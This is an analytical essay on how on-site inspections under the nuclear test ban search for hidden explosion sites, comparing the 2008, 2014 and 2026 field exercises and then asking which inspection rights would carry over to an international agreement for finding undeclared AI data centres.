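Suppose aftershocks cluster under a valley. To find out whether anyone has drilled there, the team sends a crew with magnetometers, who find what looks like a long steel casing. To check whether the casing belongs to a water well, the team can ask the inspected state for records, look for a pump and sample the soil gas. If the records fit and the gas shows no sign of a nuclear explosion, the team gives the valley a lower priority and sends the crew elsewhere.

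Tuckwell explained during a 2012 rehearsal that the team ranks information by how much it matters to the team's most critical questions (CTBTO's *How does it all start?*). By that standard, a survey is a poor use of time if its result wouldn't change what the team does next. Teams may be tempted to use an instrument simply because they brought it. Sweeney (2013) records in *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* that the planners of a later exercise wanted equipment to be chosen according to the search logic rather than a wish to demonstrate it.

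### Looking, measuring radiation and sampling gas

Inspectors mostly use geophysics late in the search. In *Putting the CTBT into practice*, Coxhead and Jepsen (2009) expect the team to start by identifying areas of several square kilometres or less. Some inspectors would look from the ground and the air for equipment, earthworks and cracks, while others measured gamma radiation and took samples. In a 2014 exercise in Jordan, the early work left more than 20 areas for closer inspection, according to Global Issues' *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014).

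Crews can make the first gamma survey from vehicles. Granite naturally raises the reading, so they compare each place with its surroundings and take samples to identify the isotopes. They also pump gas from the upper layers of the soil to look for radioactive xenon and argon-37. According to the US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), inspectors would probably detect these gases within 150 days for a one-kiloton test.

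By then, most of the signal would come from argon. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, so about 5% of it remains after 150 days. Xenon-133 has a half-life of just over 5 days, so only two or three billionths of it remain. But the gases also need time to seep to the surface, so an early sample without them may only mean that the team took it too soon.

Gas evidence and geophysics complement each other because they work at different scales. The National Research Council estimates that inspectors need to know the location to within a few kilometres to find seeping gas, and to within about 100 metres to drill. Gas can follow a fault and surface well to the side of the cavity. A positive sample could therefore show that a nuclear explosion took place, but geophysicists would still have to find exactly where.

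### What a second method adds

Suppose the early work leaves 200 candidate places, one of which is the explosion site. A method flags the true site with a probability of 0.8 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 199, or about 10 places. The chance that a flagged place is real is

0.8 / (0.8 + 9.95) = 7%

The method seems accurate, but most of its alarms are false because there are so many more innocent places than real ones. If the team now applies another method of the same quality to the flagged places, the true site passes both with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. About half an innocent place (9.95 × 0.05) remains on average, so the chance becomes

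0.64 / (0.64 + 0.50) = 56%

| Methods a place has passed | Innocent places left, on average | Chance that the true site is still on the list | Chance that a place on the list is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 199 | 100% | 0.5% |
| One | 10 | 80% | 7% |
| Two | 0.5 | 64% | 56% |
| Three | 0.02 | 51% | 95% |

With each added method, the places on the list become more credible, but the true site is more likely to have dropped off it.

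The example also assumes there was a nuclear test, which the inspection is supposed to establish. If the chance of a test somewhere among the 200 places was 50% at the start, a place that passed two methods would have a 39% chance of being the test site.

These figures hold only if the methods are independent, meaning that a place that causes a false alarm in one method is no more likely than any other to cause one in the next. Many geophysical methods are not independent. Broken, wet rock in a natural fault zone slows seismic waves and conducts electricity well, so it can cause a false alarm in both an active seismic and an electrical survey. A limestone cave can cause one in both a gravity and an electrical survey. If half of the false alarms from one method also appeared in the other, about five would remain instead of 0.5. A place flagged by both methods would then have only an 11% chance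 of being real.

A team therefore gains more from combining methods that respond to different things. A fault zone that produces a gravity low and slow seismic waves would not also produce a steel casing or fresh fission products. The methods are still not fully independent, because a deep and carefully prepared test would be harder to find with any of them.

The first method misses the true site in 20% of cases, and later surveys cannot then find it because they cover only the places the first method flagged. There is still a 39% chance that both methods will wrongly flag at least one of the other 199 places, and the team might spend its last weeks preparing to drill there.

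One remedy is to make the initial screening less strict. If the screening caught 95% of true sites but flagged 20% of innocent ones, the true site would pass both methods 76% of the time instead of 64%. But the team would have to examine about 41 places with the other method instead of 11, and a place that passed both would be the true site only 28% of the time. The team can also return to places it has rejected. If closer inspection rules out everything on the list, it makes sense to ask whether the early surveys missed the site.

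### Drilling

Weapons testers used to drill into explosion sites routinely. *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1989 report, describes how American crews drilled back into the solidified melt and used the samples to determine how a device had performed. The crews knew exactly where the device had been, whereas inspectors would have to drill where surveys suggested it had been, using equipment brought in from abroad.

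Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, studied what such a rig would need. *Slimhole drilling and directional drilling for on-site inspections* (1995) recommends equipment light enough to airlift and able to drill at an angle, because the ground directly above the cavity may be unsuitable. Drilling at an angle would also let a crew try several directions from one place. *Rapid deployment drilling system for on-site inspections under a comprehensive test ban* (1999) describes a design based on coiled tubing, a continuous pipe that unwinds from a reel. The rig would drill a narrow hole, using mainly air and foam to save water. A contractor modified its gamma detector to give reliable readings up to 64,000 counts per second, compared with fewer than 200 in ordinary oil and gas work.

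If the rig stood 250 metres to the side of the reference cavity, the distance the survey truck kept in Nevada, a straight hole would be about 290 metres long. A directional error of 2.4 degrees would be enough to miss the cavity. Drilling would take about two and a half days, assuming the crew drilled 5 metres an hour around the clock. But they would first have to bring in the rig, prepare the ground and set up the safety equipment. If the team proposed drilling on day 45 and the Executive Council took the full 72 hours to vote, only 12 days would remain before the normal limit. Drilling would probably require an extension unless the team found the site early.

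The hole may also release radioactive gas under pressure. MacLeod (2015), in *Drilling to Obtain Radionuclide Samples*, calls for radiation alarms, sample-handling equipment and special blowout preventers, which are valves that can seal the well. Crews also face ordinary drilling hazards such as hydrogen sulphide. MacLeod warns that former testing states have lost much of the necessary skill. He suggests sampling gas from the borehole and particles from the drill cuttings without trying to enter the cavity, which would be safer and require less precise aim. But most of the radioactive products are in the melt, so this approach might find much less.

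Planning for drilling was still at an early stage when the CTBTO's experts discussed it in 2015. *Drilling to Obtain Radioactive Samples* (Hawkins, 2015) calls for a concept of operations covering equipment, permits, training and crew protection. A test in a tunnel would present different problems from one in a vertical shaft. *Understanding the Challenges of OSI Drilling to Safely Recover Relevant Radiological Samples* (Dekin, 2015) notes that the organisers of the 2014 exercise deliberately left drilling out.

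A sample of fresh melt containing fission products would be about the strongest proof an inspection could produce. The mixture of isotopes also helps to date the explosion, which is essential at a former test site, where old melt is radioactive too. Zirconium-95 has a half-life of 64 days and cerium-144 has a half-life of 285 days, so the ratio between them halves roughly every 12 weeks. Caesium-137 would be much less useful for dating because its 30-year half-life makes a recent test hard to distinguish from an old one.

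Finding no radioactivity in a hole proves much less. Suppose the team knows only that the cavity lies within 100 metres of a point. Seen from above, the reference cavity covers 1.4% of that circle, so a single vertical hole would almost certainly miss it. Narrowing the circle to a radius of 20 metres raises the chance of a hit to 36%. If the team was 56% confident in the site before drilling, an empty hole in this smaller circle would reduce its confidence only to about 45%. A hole that narrowly missed the cavity might still pick up gas from the surrounding cracks, depending on how far the gas has spread and how much has decayed.

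### Who draws the conclusion

The inspectors leave the judgement on compliance to the Executive Council. The inspected state countersigns their preliminary findings only to acknowledge the content. Coxhead and Jepsen contrast this with nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the international agency assesses the evidence and reports on compliance. Under the test ban, each state has to analyse the data itself or rely on others to do so. Coxhead and Jepsen expect many states to keep the necessary expertise in national data centres, the offices that already study recordings from the monitoring network.

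States can therefore read the same report differently without being dishonest. Suppose the findings are 100 times as likely if there was a nuclear test as if there was not. A government that thought a test 50% likely beforehand should now be about 99% sure, while an ally of the inspected state that thought it 1% likely should be only about 50% sure. A radioactive sample would bring their estimates closer together than another geophysical anomaly would, because it is so hard to explain without a nuclear test.

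### The chance of success

The National Research Council concluded in 2012 that an inspection would have a "high likelihood" of finding evidence of a nuclear explosion larger than about 0.1 kilotons if monitoring had located the event precisely enough in advance and nobody hindered the inspectors. It expected inspections to be ineffective for much smaller tests unless they had other help, such as intelligence from human sources.

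The study bases the judgement on a combination of traces, including aftershocks, surface disturbance, buried equipment and escaping gas, because inspectors cannot count on finding the cavity by geophysics. A 0.1-kiloton test in the same rock as the reference cavity would leave a cavity with a radius of about 5.6 metres, which at the same depth would reduce gravity by only about half a microgal. Gas may be more likely to escape after a small test than after a large one, because larger explosions may more easily form the compressed shell that seals the rock. The study notes that many, if not most, tests of around one kiloton released detectable radioactive gases.

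The study seems too optimistic about restricted-access sites. It argues that a cheating state would show inspectors where to look by closing an area, and that inspectors could still work within 1,000 metres of the explosion, where gas sampling, geophysics and slanted drilling should be effective. But a state could also close other areas as decoys. At 1,000 metres to the side, the reference cavity would reduce gravity by less than 0.02 microgals, and a straight borehole to the cavity would have to run for about a kilometre at only 9 degrees below the horizontal.

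The study records doubts about whether a request for an inspection could win the 30 votes it needs and whether managed access would leave the team enough freedom. It also assumes that if the United States had enough evidence to request an inspection, it would probably already know whether there had been a nuclear explosion. The inspection would then serve mainly to convince other countries, and evidence that can be shared publicly is more useful for that than secret intelligence. The committee agreed with an earlier study that the possibility of an inspection deters cheating and gives innocent states a way to clear their names.

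Treaty opponents might also argue that only radioactive material shows that an explosion was nuclear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test*. In that test, 61 of the network's seismic stations recorded the explosion, but nobody reported radioactive traces. The National Research Council thinks a borehole casing, signs of containment work or the cavity itself may be considered sufficient proof. These might persuade a government that was already suspicious, but each could have an innocent explanation. Coxhead and Jepsen accept that a fully contained test with its equipment removed would be harder to find, though they think geophysics could locate a deep cavity if satellite images or other information gave an accurate position.

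Later work has improved parts of the search but has not settled these disagreements. The direct detection of the Channel Tunnel at 90 metres makes active seismic surveys more credible than they were in 2012, when the National Research Council still listed them among the techniques needing development. The monitoring network has also grown, and the Open Nuclear Network (2024) judges that it can reliably detect all but the smallest test explosions. However, more sensitive monitoring may lead to inspection requests for weaker events, and weaker tests leave less for inspectors to find.

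## The exercises in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia

An integrated field exercise rehearses a whole inspection. One team plays the inspectors and another plays the inspected state, and the inspectors don't know what the organisers have hidden. Trials over caves and tunnels, by contrast, usually test one method at a time, and the people running them know where the target is. The CTBTO has staged three integrated field exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. According to the CTBTO, Kazakhstan also hosted smaller exercises in 1999, 2002 and 2005.

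None of these exercises could include a nuclear explosion, so the organisers used invented data, planted objects and whatever the ground already contained. These substitutes limit what an exercise can prove.

### Kazakhstan, 2008

In the scenario, an event of magnitude 4.05 shook the fictional state of Arcania on 22 August 2008, in a zone where Arcania had tested nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. Arcania blamed an earthquake. Its neighbour and rival, Fiducia, had its own information about suspicious activity in the zone and requested an inspection. CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)* also mentions an unexplained release of radioactive caesium-137. The magnitude is close to that of the one-kiloton chemical explosion in Nevada in 1993, so the inspectors were looking for the kind of small test that might lead to a real inspection.

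The fullest account of the Kazakhstan exercise is Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*. The inspection area, on the former Semipalatinsk test site, measured 25 by 40 kilometres and contained about 30 boreholes from real underground tests. About 200 people took part. The inspection team had 49 members, with no more than 40 in the field at once. The CTBTO spent about $6 million, the European Union added about $900,000, and eight states contributed equipment.

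The team had much less time than the treaty allows. The organisers shortened the inspection to 23 days, with field work on 17 of them, and Kazakhstan limited the inspectors to six hours a day in the field for safety reasons. If 40 people had used every permitted hour, they would have had about four person-hours per square kilometre, including driving time across a steppe with almost no roads.

In the initial period, inspectors searched from a helicopter and on the ground, measured gamma radiation and set up 28 seismic mini-arrays. Most of the arrays were in place by 8 September, 17 days after the supposed explosion. By then, according to the simplest form of Omori's law, the aftershock rate would have fallen to a seventeenth of its value on day 1. Since there had been no explosion, there were no aftershocks to detect.

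On 10 and 11 September, the network detected and located several small blasts at the edge of the inspection area, each equivalent to some kilograms of dynamite. Local people had apparently set them off. Because the blasts weren't part of the scenario, they are better evidence of the network's abilities than a planned demonstration would have been. But the sound that a blast near the surface sends through the air can help analysts recognise it, and they wouldn't have that help with a deep aftershock.

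The inspectors also noticed several of about a dozen suspicious features in the area. They saw trucks at a building site with no construction under way, a patch of scraped ground, an orange trailer and tent with no obvious purpose, and a new-looking concrete platform that covered a borehole. They could not tell whether these features were related, and the seismic data did not give them a firm location for the event.

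In their progress report of 12 September, the inspectors therefore refused to rule out any part of the inspection area, but named three places as priorities. The refusal frustrated the officials playing Arcania, but it was sensible because later surveys would have skipped any ground excluded at this stage.

### A dispute over a closed area

From the first day, the inspectors wanted to enter an area Arcania had closed. Arcania said it was still clearing unexploded shells from an old firing range there, and it also banned flights over the area. On 15 September, two weeks into the 23-day inspection, Arcania announced that the clearance was complete and opened part of the area. At the same time, it declared a restricted-access site inside the area, measuring 2 by 2 kilometres, the largest size the treaty permits, and kept the inspectors 500 metres away from three of its sides.

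Those 500 metres would have enlarged the closed ground from 4 to about 7.5 square kilometres, even without the land on the fourth side. The nearest possible instrument would have been 1.5 kilometres from the centre of the site instead of 1. Wang Jun, who led the inspectors, accepted the restricted-access site but argued that Arcania had no right to limit movement outside it. John Walker, a British disarmament expert who played Arcania's chief negotiator, told him to take it or leave it. Wang announced that his team would pack up the next day.

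That evening, Wang consulted the official playing the Director-General and then offered Walker a compromise in which his team would make another flight over the site with gamma-ray detectors. Walker agreed.

Wang had a good case, because the treaty lets inspectors place instruments up to the boundary of a restricted-access site. Walker could have cited the paragraph giving the inspected state the final decision on access. The compromise let the inspection continue and gave the team a flight that Arcania could have refused. However, half a metre of soil absorbs more than 99% of the gamma rays from caesium-137, so the flight could have found radioactive material on the surface but could not have ruled out a sealed underground test, which a state is more likely to hide in such a place.

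### What the surveys achieved

The continuation period began on 14 September and left only about ten days for the other geophysical surveys. A helicopter towed a magnetometer over most of the inspection area, which suggests that magnetic mapping from the air can cover a large area in the time available. On the ground, inspectors used hand-held magnetometers, radar that reached down to about 5 metres, and electrodes that measured conductivity to depths of up to 100 metres. According to the CTBTO, they also used artificial electromagnetic fields to survey to depths of 500 metres or more. *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, a poster by Summers and Bramnik, who planned the 2026 exercise at the CTBTO, compares the techniques in all three exercises. For this one, it lists only the electrode method, and only as partly tested.

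The comparison also shows that the team in Kazakhstan had no gravity mapping, active seismic surveys or resonance seismometry, which are the main techniques for finding a cavity. Yet this was the one large exercise that certainly took place above real explosion damage at depth, since the old Soviet explosions had all created cavities, even if many had later collapsed.

The inspectors detected magnetic traces of the old tests as well as the disturbed groundwater that Tuckwell described. Wang said that the airborne survey gave very good results over real test sites. The signals probably came from steel casings or a wide zone of altered rock, since the magnetic effect of a cavity alone is too weak. The inspectors also had visible signs to guide their search. A despatch from the exercise by the Acronym Institute describes a landscape full of craters, ruined buildings and old boreholes.

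The team found no evidence of a recent nuclear explosion, and according to CTBTO's account, an earthquake had most probably caused the suspicious data. A real Executive Council would have had reason to be cautious about this result, because the team had only ten days of surveys and no method suited to finding a cavity, and could easily have missed a well-sealed test.

The search for radioactivity was even less realistic. The Kazakh hosts did not allow the team to take soil samples. The team could collect air samples, but the organisers had to invent the results. Inspectors praised a mobile argon-37 detector donated by China, but Summers and Bramnik classify its use as only a demonstration. Wang nevertheless claimed that his team would have found any relevant radioactive material present. The exercise gives little support for this claim, because the team could not take samples and obtain real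 results from them.

### The faults that shaped the next exercise

Some of the worst problems were mundane. The base was at least four hours' drive from the nearest town, and strong wind, rain and cold delayed its construction and held up the first flight by several days. Impurities in the local diesel repeatedly stopped the computer-controlled generators that the organisers had brought, halting work at the base. Simpler Kazakh generators ran on the same fuel without trouble. Some donated instruments had arrived just before the exercise, so inspectors had to use unfamiliar equipment.

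The rules also needed work. Diplomats in Vienna had been drafting an operational manual for inspections, which by 2005 ran to 766 pages and had many unresolved points. For the exercise, they agreed on a test version of 174 pages. In the field, the inspectors and Arcania still argued about whether Arcania could comment on the progress report before the inspectors sent it to Vienna. It was also unclear what inspectors should do with information outside their mandate that they had collected by accident. If they had to delete all the data from the mission on which they collected it, an inspected state could use one stray photograph to make them discard a day's data.

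Some governments had wanted to forbid satellite navigation in case it revealed the exact positions of secret sites. The inspectors used GPS throughout the exercise without any trouble, and by 2008 anyone could find detailed satellite images of such sites on the internet.

A separate evaluation team of CTBTO staff and outside experts watched the work, interviewed participants and expected to write several hundred pages. Reviews of the exercise led to a workshop on what to fix first. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16* lists the technical priorities as sampling and analysing radioactive material (especially gases), visual observation, infrared and multispectral imaging, and active seismic surveys. Workshop participants also called for better communications, data handling, and health and safety. They concluded that the CTBTO's inspection division did not have enough staff with the expertise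 to develop all this.

The workshop suggested comparing how useful each part of an inspection is with how well developed it is, so that useful but undeveloped techniques would come first. Measurable milestones would show whether work on them was on schedule. The CTBTO then produced an action plan that guided its preparations for the next exercise. The plan left out resonance seismometry, understandably, since specialists still could not define the technique.

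### Jordan, 2014

In the two years before it rehearsed a full inspection again in Jordan, the CTBTO ran three build-up exercises to practise the parts separately. One was held in Veszprém, Hungary, in 2013. Together, the three covered the launch, the work before and after field operations, and the field operations themselves.

The Jordan exercise lasted five weeks in November and December 2014, in an area of 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea. *Geophysics, Remote Sensing, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) Integrated Field Exercise* (Sussman, Macleod and colleagues, 2015) reports more than 250 participants from about 50 countries, including people working in Austria, where part of the exercise took place. Their inclusion may explain why other accounts give a lower figure of more than 200. The organisers brought 150 tonnes of equipment, three times as much as in Kazakhstan.

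No nuclear explosions had taken place in Jordan, so the scenario writers had to create the evidence. In EARTH magazine's *On-site inspections* (Oleson, 2015), Gordon MacLeod, who managed the exercise, explained that they first asked how a real nuclear test would appear to the global monitoring network, then worked backwards to decide what inspectors should find on the ground.

The exercise writers modelled a seismic event, which gave the inspection team its reason to look for aftershocks nearby. Inspectors could use airborne images to look for freshly exposed ground, imported materials and other signs of construction. The writers had also buried borehole casings and pipes for the geophysicists to find. *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques* (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016) describes the same preparations.

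The inspectors could therefore practise the whole sequence of a search. They set out all 50 seismic stations, compared with about 30 in Kazakhstan, and searched from the air and on the ground. The team could then send crews with magnetometers, radar and electrical instruments to the places this early work had singled out. Each step depended on specialists in different fields passing on their results, which a trial of one instrument cannot test.

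Using modelled earthquake waves made the seismic part easier to control but less realistic. Installing the stations was real work, and the background noise they recorded was real. But the modelled waves did not pass through the damaged rock around a cavity, and such rock may have led analysts to misplace real aftershocks. An exercise also leaves out one of the main sources of error if the people who create the data assume the same wave speeds as the analysts who locate the events.

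The buried objects were a fair test of the shallow methods. A steel object with a magnetic moment of 100 A m² produces a field of up to 160 nanotesla at a distance of 5 metres, which an inspector walking over it can hardly miss, though choosing where to walk is harder. A casing just below the surface is also a realistic clue, because a state might well cut the casing off and cover what remains.

The same objects would have been almost useless for testing gravity mapping, which the team in Jordan used fully, according to Summers and Bramnik. An empty pipe 30 centimetres wide with its centre a metre below the gravimeter would reduce gravity by no more than about 2 microgals, and its steel wall would cancel part of that. Even the full 2 microgals would be too small to distinguish from the usual error at a single station. A crew could practise collecting, correcting and mapping gravity data in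 Jordan, but the planted pipes could not test whether the crew would recognise a cavity.

Summers and Bramnik's comparison also shows that the team in the exercise relied on member states for gamma measurements, detection of radioactive gases, infrared and multispectral imaging, and active seismic surveys, which it could carry out only in part. A government that lends an instrument for an exercise it has known about for years might be unable or unwilling to provide it within the few days that a real inspection would allow.

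Public accounts of the Jordan exercise give little detail on managed access, and none describes a dispute like the one over Arcania's restricted site. The Kazakhstan exercise is therefore still the best-documented rehearsal of managed access under the treaty.

John Walker, who had played Arcania's negotiator in 2008, led the evaluation team in Jordan. In a preliminary assessment that Inter Press Service reported, he called the exercise successful "on its own terms" and said it clearly improved on the Kazakhstan exercise and the build-up exercises. Lassina Zerbo, who then headed the CTBTO, said that on-site inspection had reached the same high level as the monitoring network and the data centre in Vienna.

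Zerbo's claim is hard to accept because the monitoring network had already recorded real nuclear tests by North Korea, while the inspection team had worked with a simulated event and shallow targets that its colleagues had chosen. Walker's narrower judgement is more convincing. However, the public accounts omit how many of the planted objects the team found, how long it took and how many false alarms it pursued, so outsiders can't calculate how well the search worked.

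### Twelve years until the next one

The treaty does not provide for a permanent corps of inspectors. The Director-General would select a team from people who normally do other jobs, so they need regular practice. Yet the gap between the large exercises in Jordan and Namibia was twelve years, compared with six between those in Kazakhstan and Jordan.

The CTBTO maintained some skills through field tests, courses and another build-up exercise, held near Gyöngyös in Hungary in summer 2024. Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024) reports that more than 130 people from 42 countries took part, including a full team of 40 surrogate inspectors. They had almost 100 tonnes of equipment and three weeks to search 382 square kilometres of hilly country. The organisers wanted to test new and updated procedures before the next large exercise.

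That exercise was originally planned for Sri Lanka in 2025, as CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025* announced. In January 2025, officials in Colombo were still planning it and expected it to bring in more than 10 million euros, according to Sri Lanka's Ministry of Defence's *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise* (2025). Sri Lanka later withdrew as host, and Namibia took its place. In November, CTBTO (2025) confirmed the new location without mentioning the change.

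The delay shows a practical weakness of exercises this large. They need a host willing to let hundreds of foreigners fly over its territory, take measurements and dig, and the CTBTO has no good substitute if that host drops out.

### Namibia, 2026

The CTBTO scheduled the Namibian exercise for 10 October to 20 November 2026, in the desert of the Erongo Region. Floyd told Chernenko in an interview that about 250 people from more than 60 countries took part. Inspectors entered the country at Walvis Bay and were based in the coastal town of Swakopmund. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) gives the search area as about 900 square kilometres and the cost as N$150 million.

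The scenario again involved no nuclear material or explosions. An international group of experts wrote it and planted objects across the area. Besides the inspectors and the inspected state, some participants played states that had requested the inspection. Floyd values this role-playing because planners cannot foresee everything on paper.

The landscape is a good test for several instruments. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) describes an area stretching from the Khan Mine to the Rössing uranium mine, with rocky ground, dry riverbeds and soil naturally rich in uranium. One of uranium's decay products emits gamma rays at 609 kiloelectronvolts, close to the 662 kiloelectronvolts that identifies caesium-137. A simple detector may fail to distinguish them, so a crew would need an instrument that separates energies well and a good survey of the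 natural background.

The dry ground should favour ground-penetrating radar, unless the soil is salty, but hamper surveys that use electrodes. Blasting and heavy lorries at a working mine would also give the seismologists realistic noise to deal with, which the empty steppe at Semipalatinsk could not provide.

Summers and Bramnik expected nearly every technique to be fully available. The aftershock stations would be able to send their data remotely, which could save the team many drives across the desert. A contractor would supply the source of vibrations for active seismic surveys and the equipment for magnetic mapping from the air. This would make the CTBTO less dependent on gifts and loans from governments, but in a real inspection, a contractor would have to be ready at a few days' notice.

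Three gaps remained in the plan. Inspectors could use the aftershock network's equipment to record vibrations for resonance seismometry, but they could not process the data. Drilling existed only as a concept. Argon-37 samples would have to go to a laboratory elsewhere, because the CTBTO was still developing its own field equipment. A sample would lose about 13% of its argon-37 each week in transit. The inspected state might also object to sending samples away, since the treaty requires the team to analyse them on site whenever it can.

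Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the organisers brought about 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia by sea and air. A real inspection team could not wait for a ship, so the exercise in Kazakhstan, where the CTBTO flew in its almost 50 tonnes, was a more demanding test of transport. It is still unclear whether the CTBTO could fly three times as much to an unexpected destination within days.

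No evaluation of the Namibian exercise is public yet. In early November, Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) showed the teams at work but gave no findings. In that report, Oleg Rozhkov, who heads the CTBTO's inspection division, stressed that this was only the third such exercise in the organisation's 30 years.

### The three exercises compared

The next table compares the exercises. The entries on techniques come from Summers and Bramnik, and those for 2026 list what the CTBTO planned to have available, which may differ from what the inspectors used.

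| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Steppe, former nuclear test site | Mountains near the Dead Sea | Desert with mines |
| Length | 23 days | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Search area | 1,000 km² | 1,000 km² | About 900 km² |
| Participants | About 200 | More than 200, or more than 250 with Austria | About 250 |
| Equipment | 50 tonnes | 150 tonnes | 150 tonnes |
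| Aftershock monitoring | About 30 stations | 50 stations | Planned, with remote data link |
| Magnetic mapping | Partly used | At least partly used | Planned |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Limited use | Fully used | Planned |
| Electrical conductivity | Partly used | Partly used | Planned |
| Gravity mapping | Not used | Fully used | Planned |
| Active seismic survey | Not used | Partly used | Planned, with contractor |
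| Resonance seismometry | Not used | Not used | Recording only |
| Drilling | Not used | Not used | Concept only |
| Known targets below the surface | Damage from old nuclear tests | Buried casings and pipes | Not public |
| Published result | Old tests detected, no new one found | "Successful" in a preliminary assessment | None yet |

The clearest progress is in the range of techniques. In 2008, the team could not carry out any gravity or active seismic surveys, and by 2026 the CTBTO expected to offer both in full. Logistics have also improved but remain a concern. Petrucci and three fellow researchers compared the 2008 and 2014 exercises and recommended strengthening logistics and data integration for the next one, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

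### How much an exercise can prove

The exercises are good evidence that the CTBTO can assemble a team of strangers from dozens of countries, keep it supplied in a harsh place and combine the work of many specialists. They also expose problems that people can find only by trying to do the work, and the organisers can then fix them. No calculation could have predicted, for example, that impurities in diesel fuel would stop an inspection.

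The exercises provide weaker evidence about negotiation. In Kazakhstan, Wang and Walker found a gap between what the treaty says and what each side thought it meant, which is useful to know before a real dispute. But Walker had no real military secret to protect and no government that would suffer if the inspectors found something. Both men also knew that some 200 people had come to practise an inspection, so neither had much interest in ending it halfway. In a real inspection, the inspected state might have refused the extra flight and let the team leave.

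Exercises also skip the hardest political step, getting the Executive Council to approve an inspection. In the Kazakhstan scenario, the Council had already approved Fiducia's request. A role-play cannot show whether 30 real governments would vote within 96 hours to inspect a powerful state.

The main problem for the search itself is that the organisers need to keep the exercise moving. They plan around the inspection team's likely behaviour and prepare "injects", messages or events that speed up the team, disrupt it or steer it elsewhere. De Silva and Wicramasinghe (2025), in *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise*, accept that an exercise needs injects but warn that they change what the team concentrates on. They also point out that organisers can choose a convenient location and make arrangements in advance, which a real inspection would not allow.

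Injects matter most when an exercise is used to judge speed. If a team has spent two weeks in the wrong valley, the organisers have good reason to send it a hint so that the other crews get to practise. The time it then takes to reach the right place is a poor guide to how long a real search would take.

Inspectors in an exercise also know that the organisers have put something there to find. A real team has to consider that there may have been no explosion, which becomes more plausible with every day without a result. The Kazakhstan exercise dealt with this better than one in which the team is sure to find a test site, because its inspectors had to report that they had no proof.

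No published account of the three exercises reports that inspectors located a deep void whose position they did not already know. In Kazakhstan, the site had real explosion damage at depth, but boreholes marked where it was, and the team had no gravity or active seismic equipment. In Jordan, the geophysical targets the organisers have described were shallow. In Namibia, old mine workings could in principle serve as deep targets, but no public account says the organisers used them this way.

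The 2024 survey of old mine workings near Gyöngyös came closest to such a test, but the crew knew where the workings were and still got only ambiguous results.

The CTBTO could close this gap without an explosion and probably at modest extra cost. It could choose an inspection area with a large underground chamber known only to the host and the organisers, remove any obvious clues at the surface and give the inspectors no map. It would then have to publish where the team looked, which places the team flagged by mistake and how close it came to finding the chamber. Finding it would be much stronger evidence than finding another buried pipe. Even a failure would help states judge how far to trust an inspection that finds nothing.

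## Which inspection rights would suit an AI agreement

An agreement that limits the training of AI systems would need a way to check suspected data centres that a state has not declared. Training a powerful model takes thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can count the chips in declared facilities, but a state could keep others in a warehouse, a disused mine or a hall cut into a mountain. The test ban has detailed rules for searching a country for something underground. Some of them would carry over to AI, but others would have to change because a data centre is a different kind of target.

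### What the proposals contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. Its writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation, and want to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans. The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. It also gives each state 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips into declared facilities. An undeclared cluster above that size would therefore be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what it was computing.

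A state with credible information about a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The suspected state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Meanwhile, officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the requesting and the inspected state would have to accept the inspectors, and no state would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

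The decision to inspect requires a consensus of the draft's own Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. The article on inspections makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Under the test ban, the suspected state has no vote.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research institute RAND that has not yet been peer reviewed, gives inspections a smaller role. It describes six main layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Inspections for undeclared clusters are only a supplement, because other evidence has to identify a suspicious site first. Baker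 and colleagues doubt that satellite images and public information would reveal a well-hidden cluster, but they expect that building one underground would cost more and involve more accomplices, any of whom might talk.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think that states can use satellites and intelligence to learn roughly what a rival is investing in computing and power, but cannot reliably learn the details of what it computes. They also assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to spread the training of large models over many sites with little loss. If so, inspectors would have to look for small data centres as well as large ones.

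An ordinary industrial building may be the most likely place to hide AI training. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle train a large model under the sea, but that a mine or an excavated cavity would make maintenance much easier. An industrial building would be easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention. Inspectors might therefore need the right to enter buildings more often than the right to conduct geophysical surveys.

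### An explosion cavity and a data hall

Analysts can use seismic waves recorded at distant stations to calculate when and roughly where a nuclear explosion happened. Switching on a data centre produces no such signal, so a request for an inspection under an AI agreement would have to rest on evidence such as electricity use, missing chips, satellite images or a witness. This evidence might arrive months late, but it might also point to a particular building or mine entrance.

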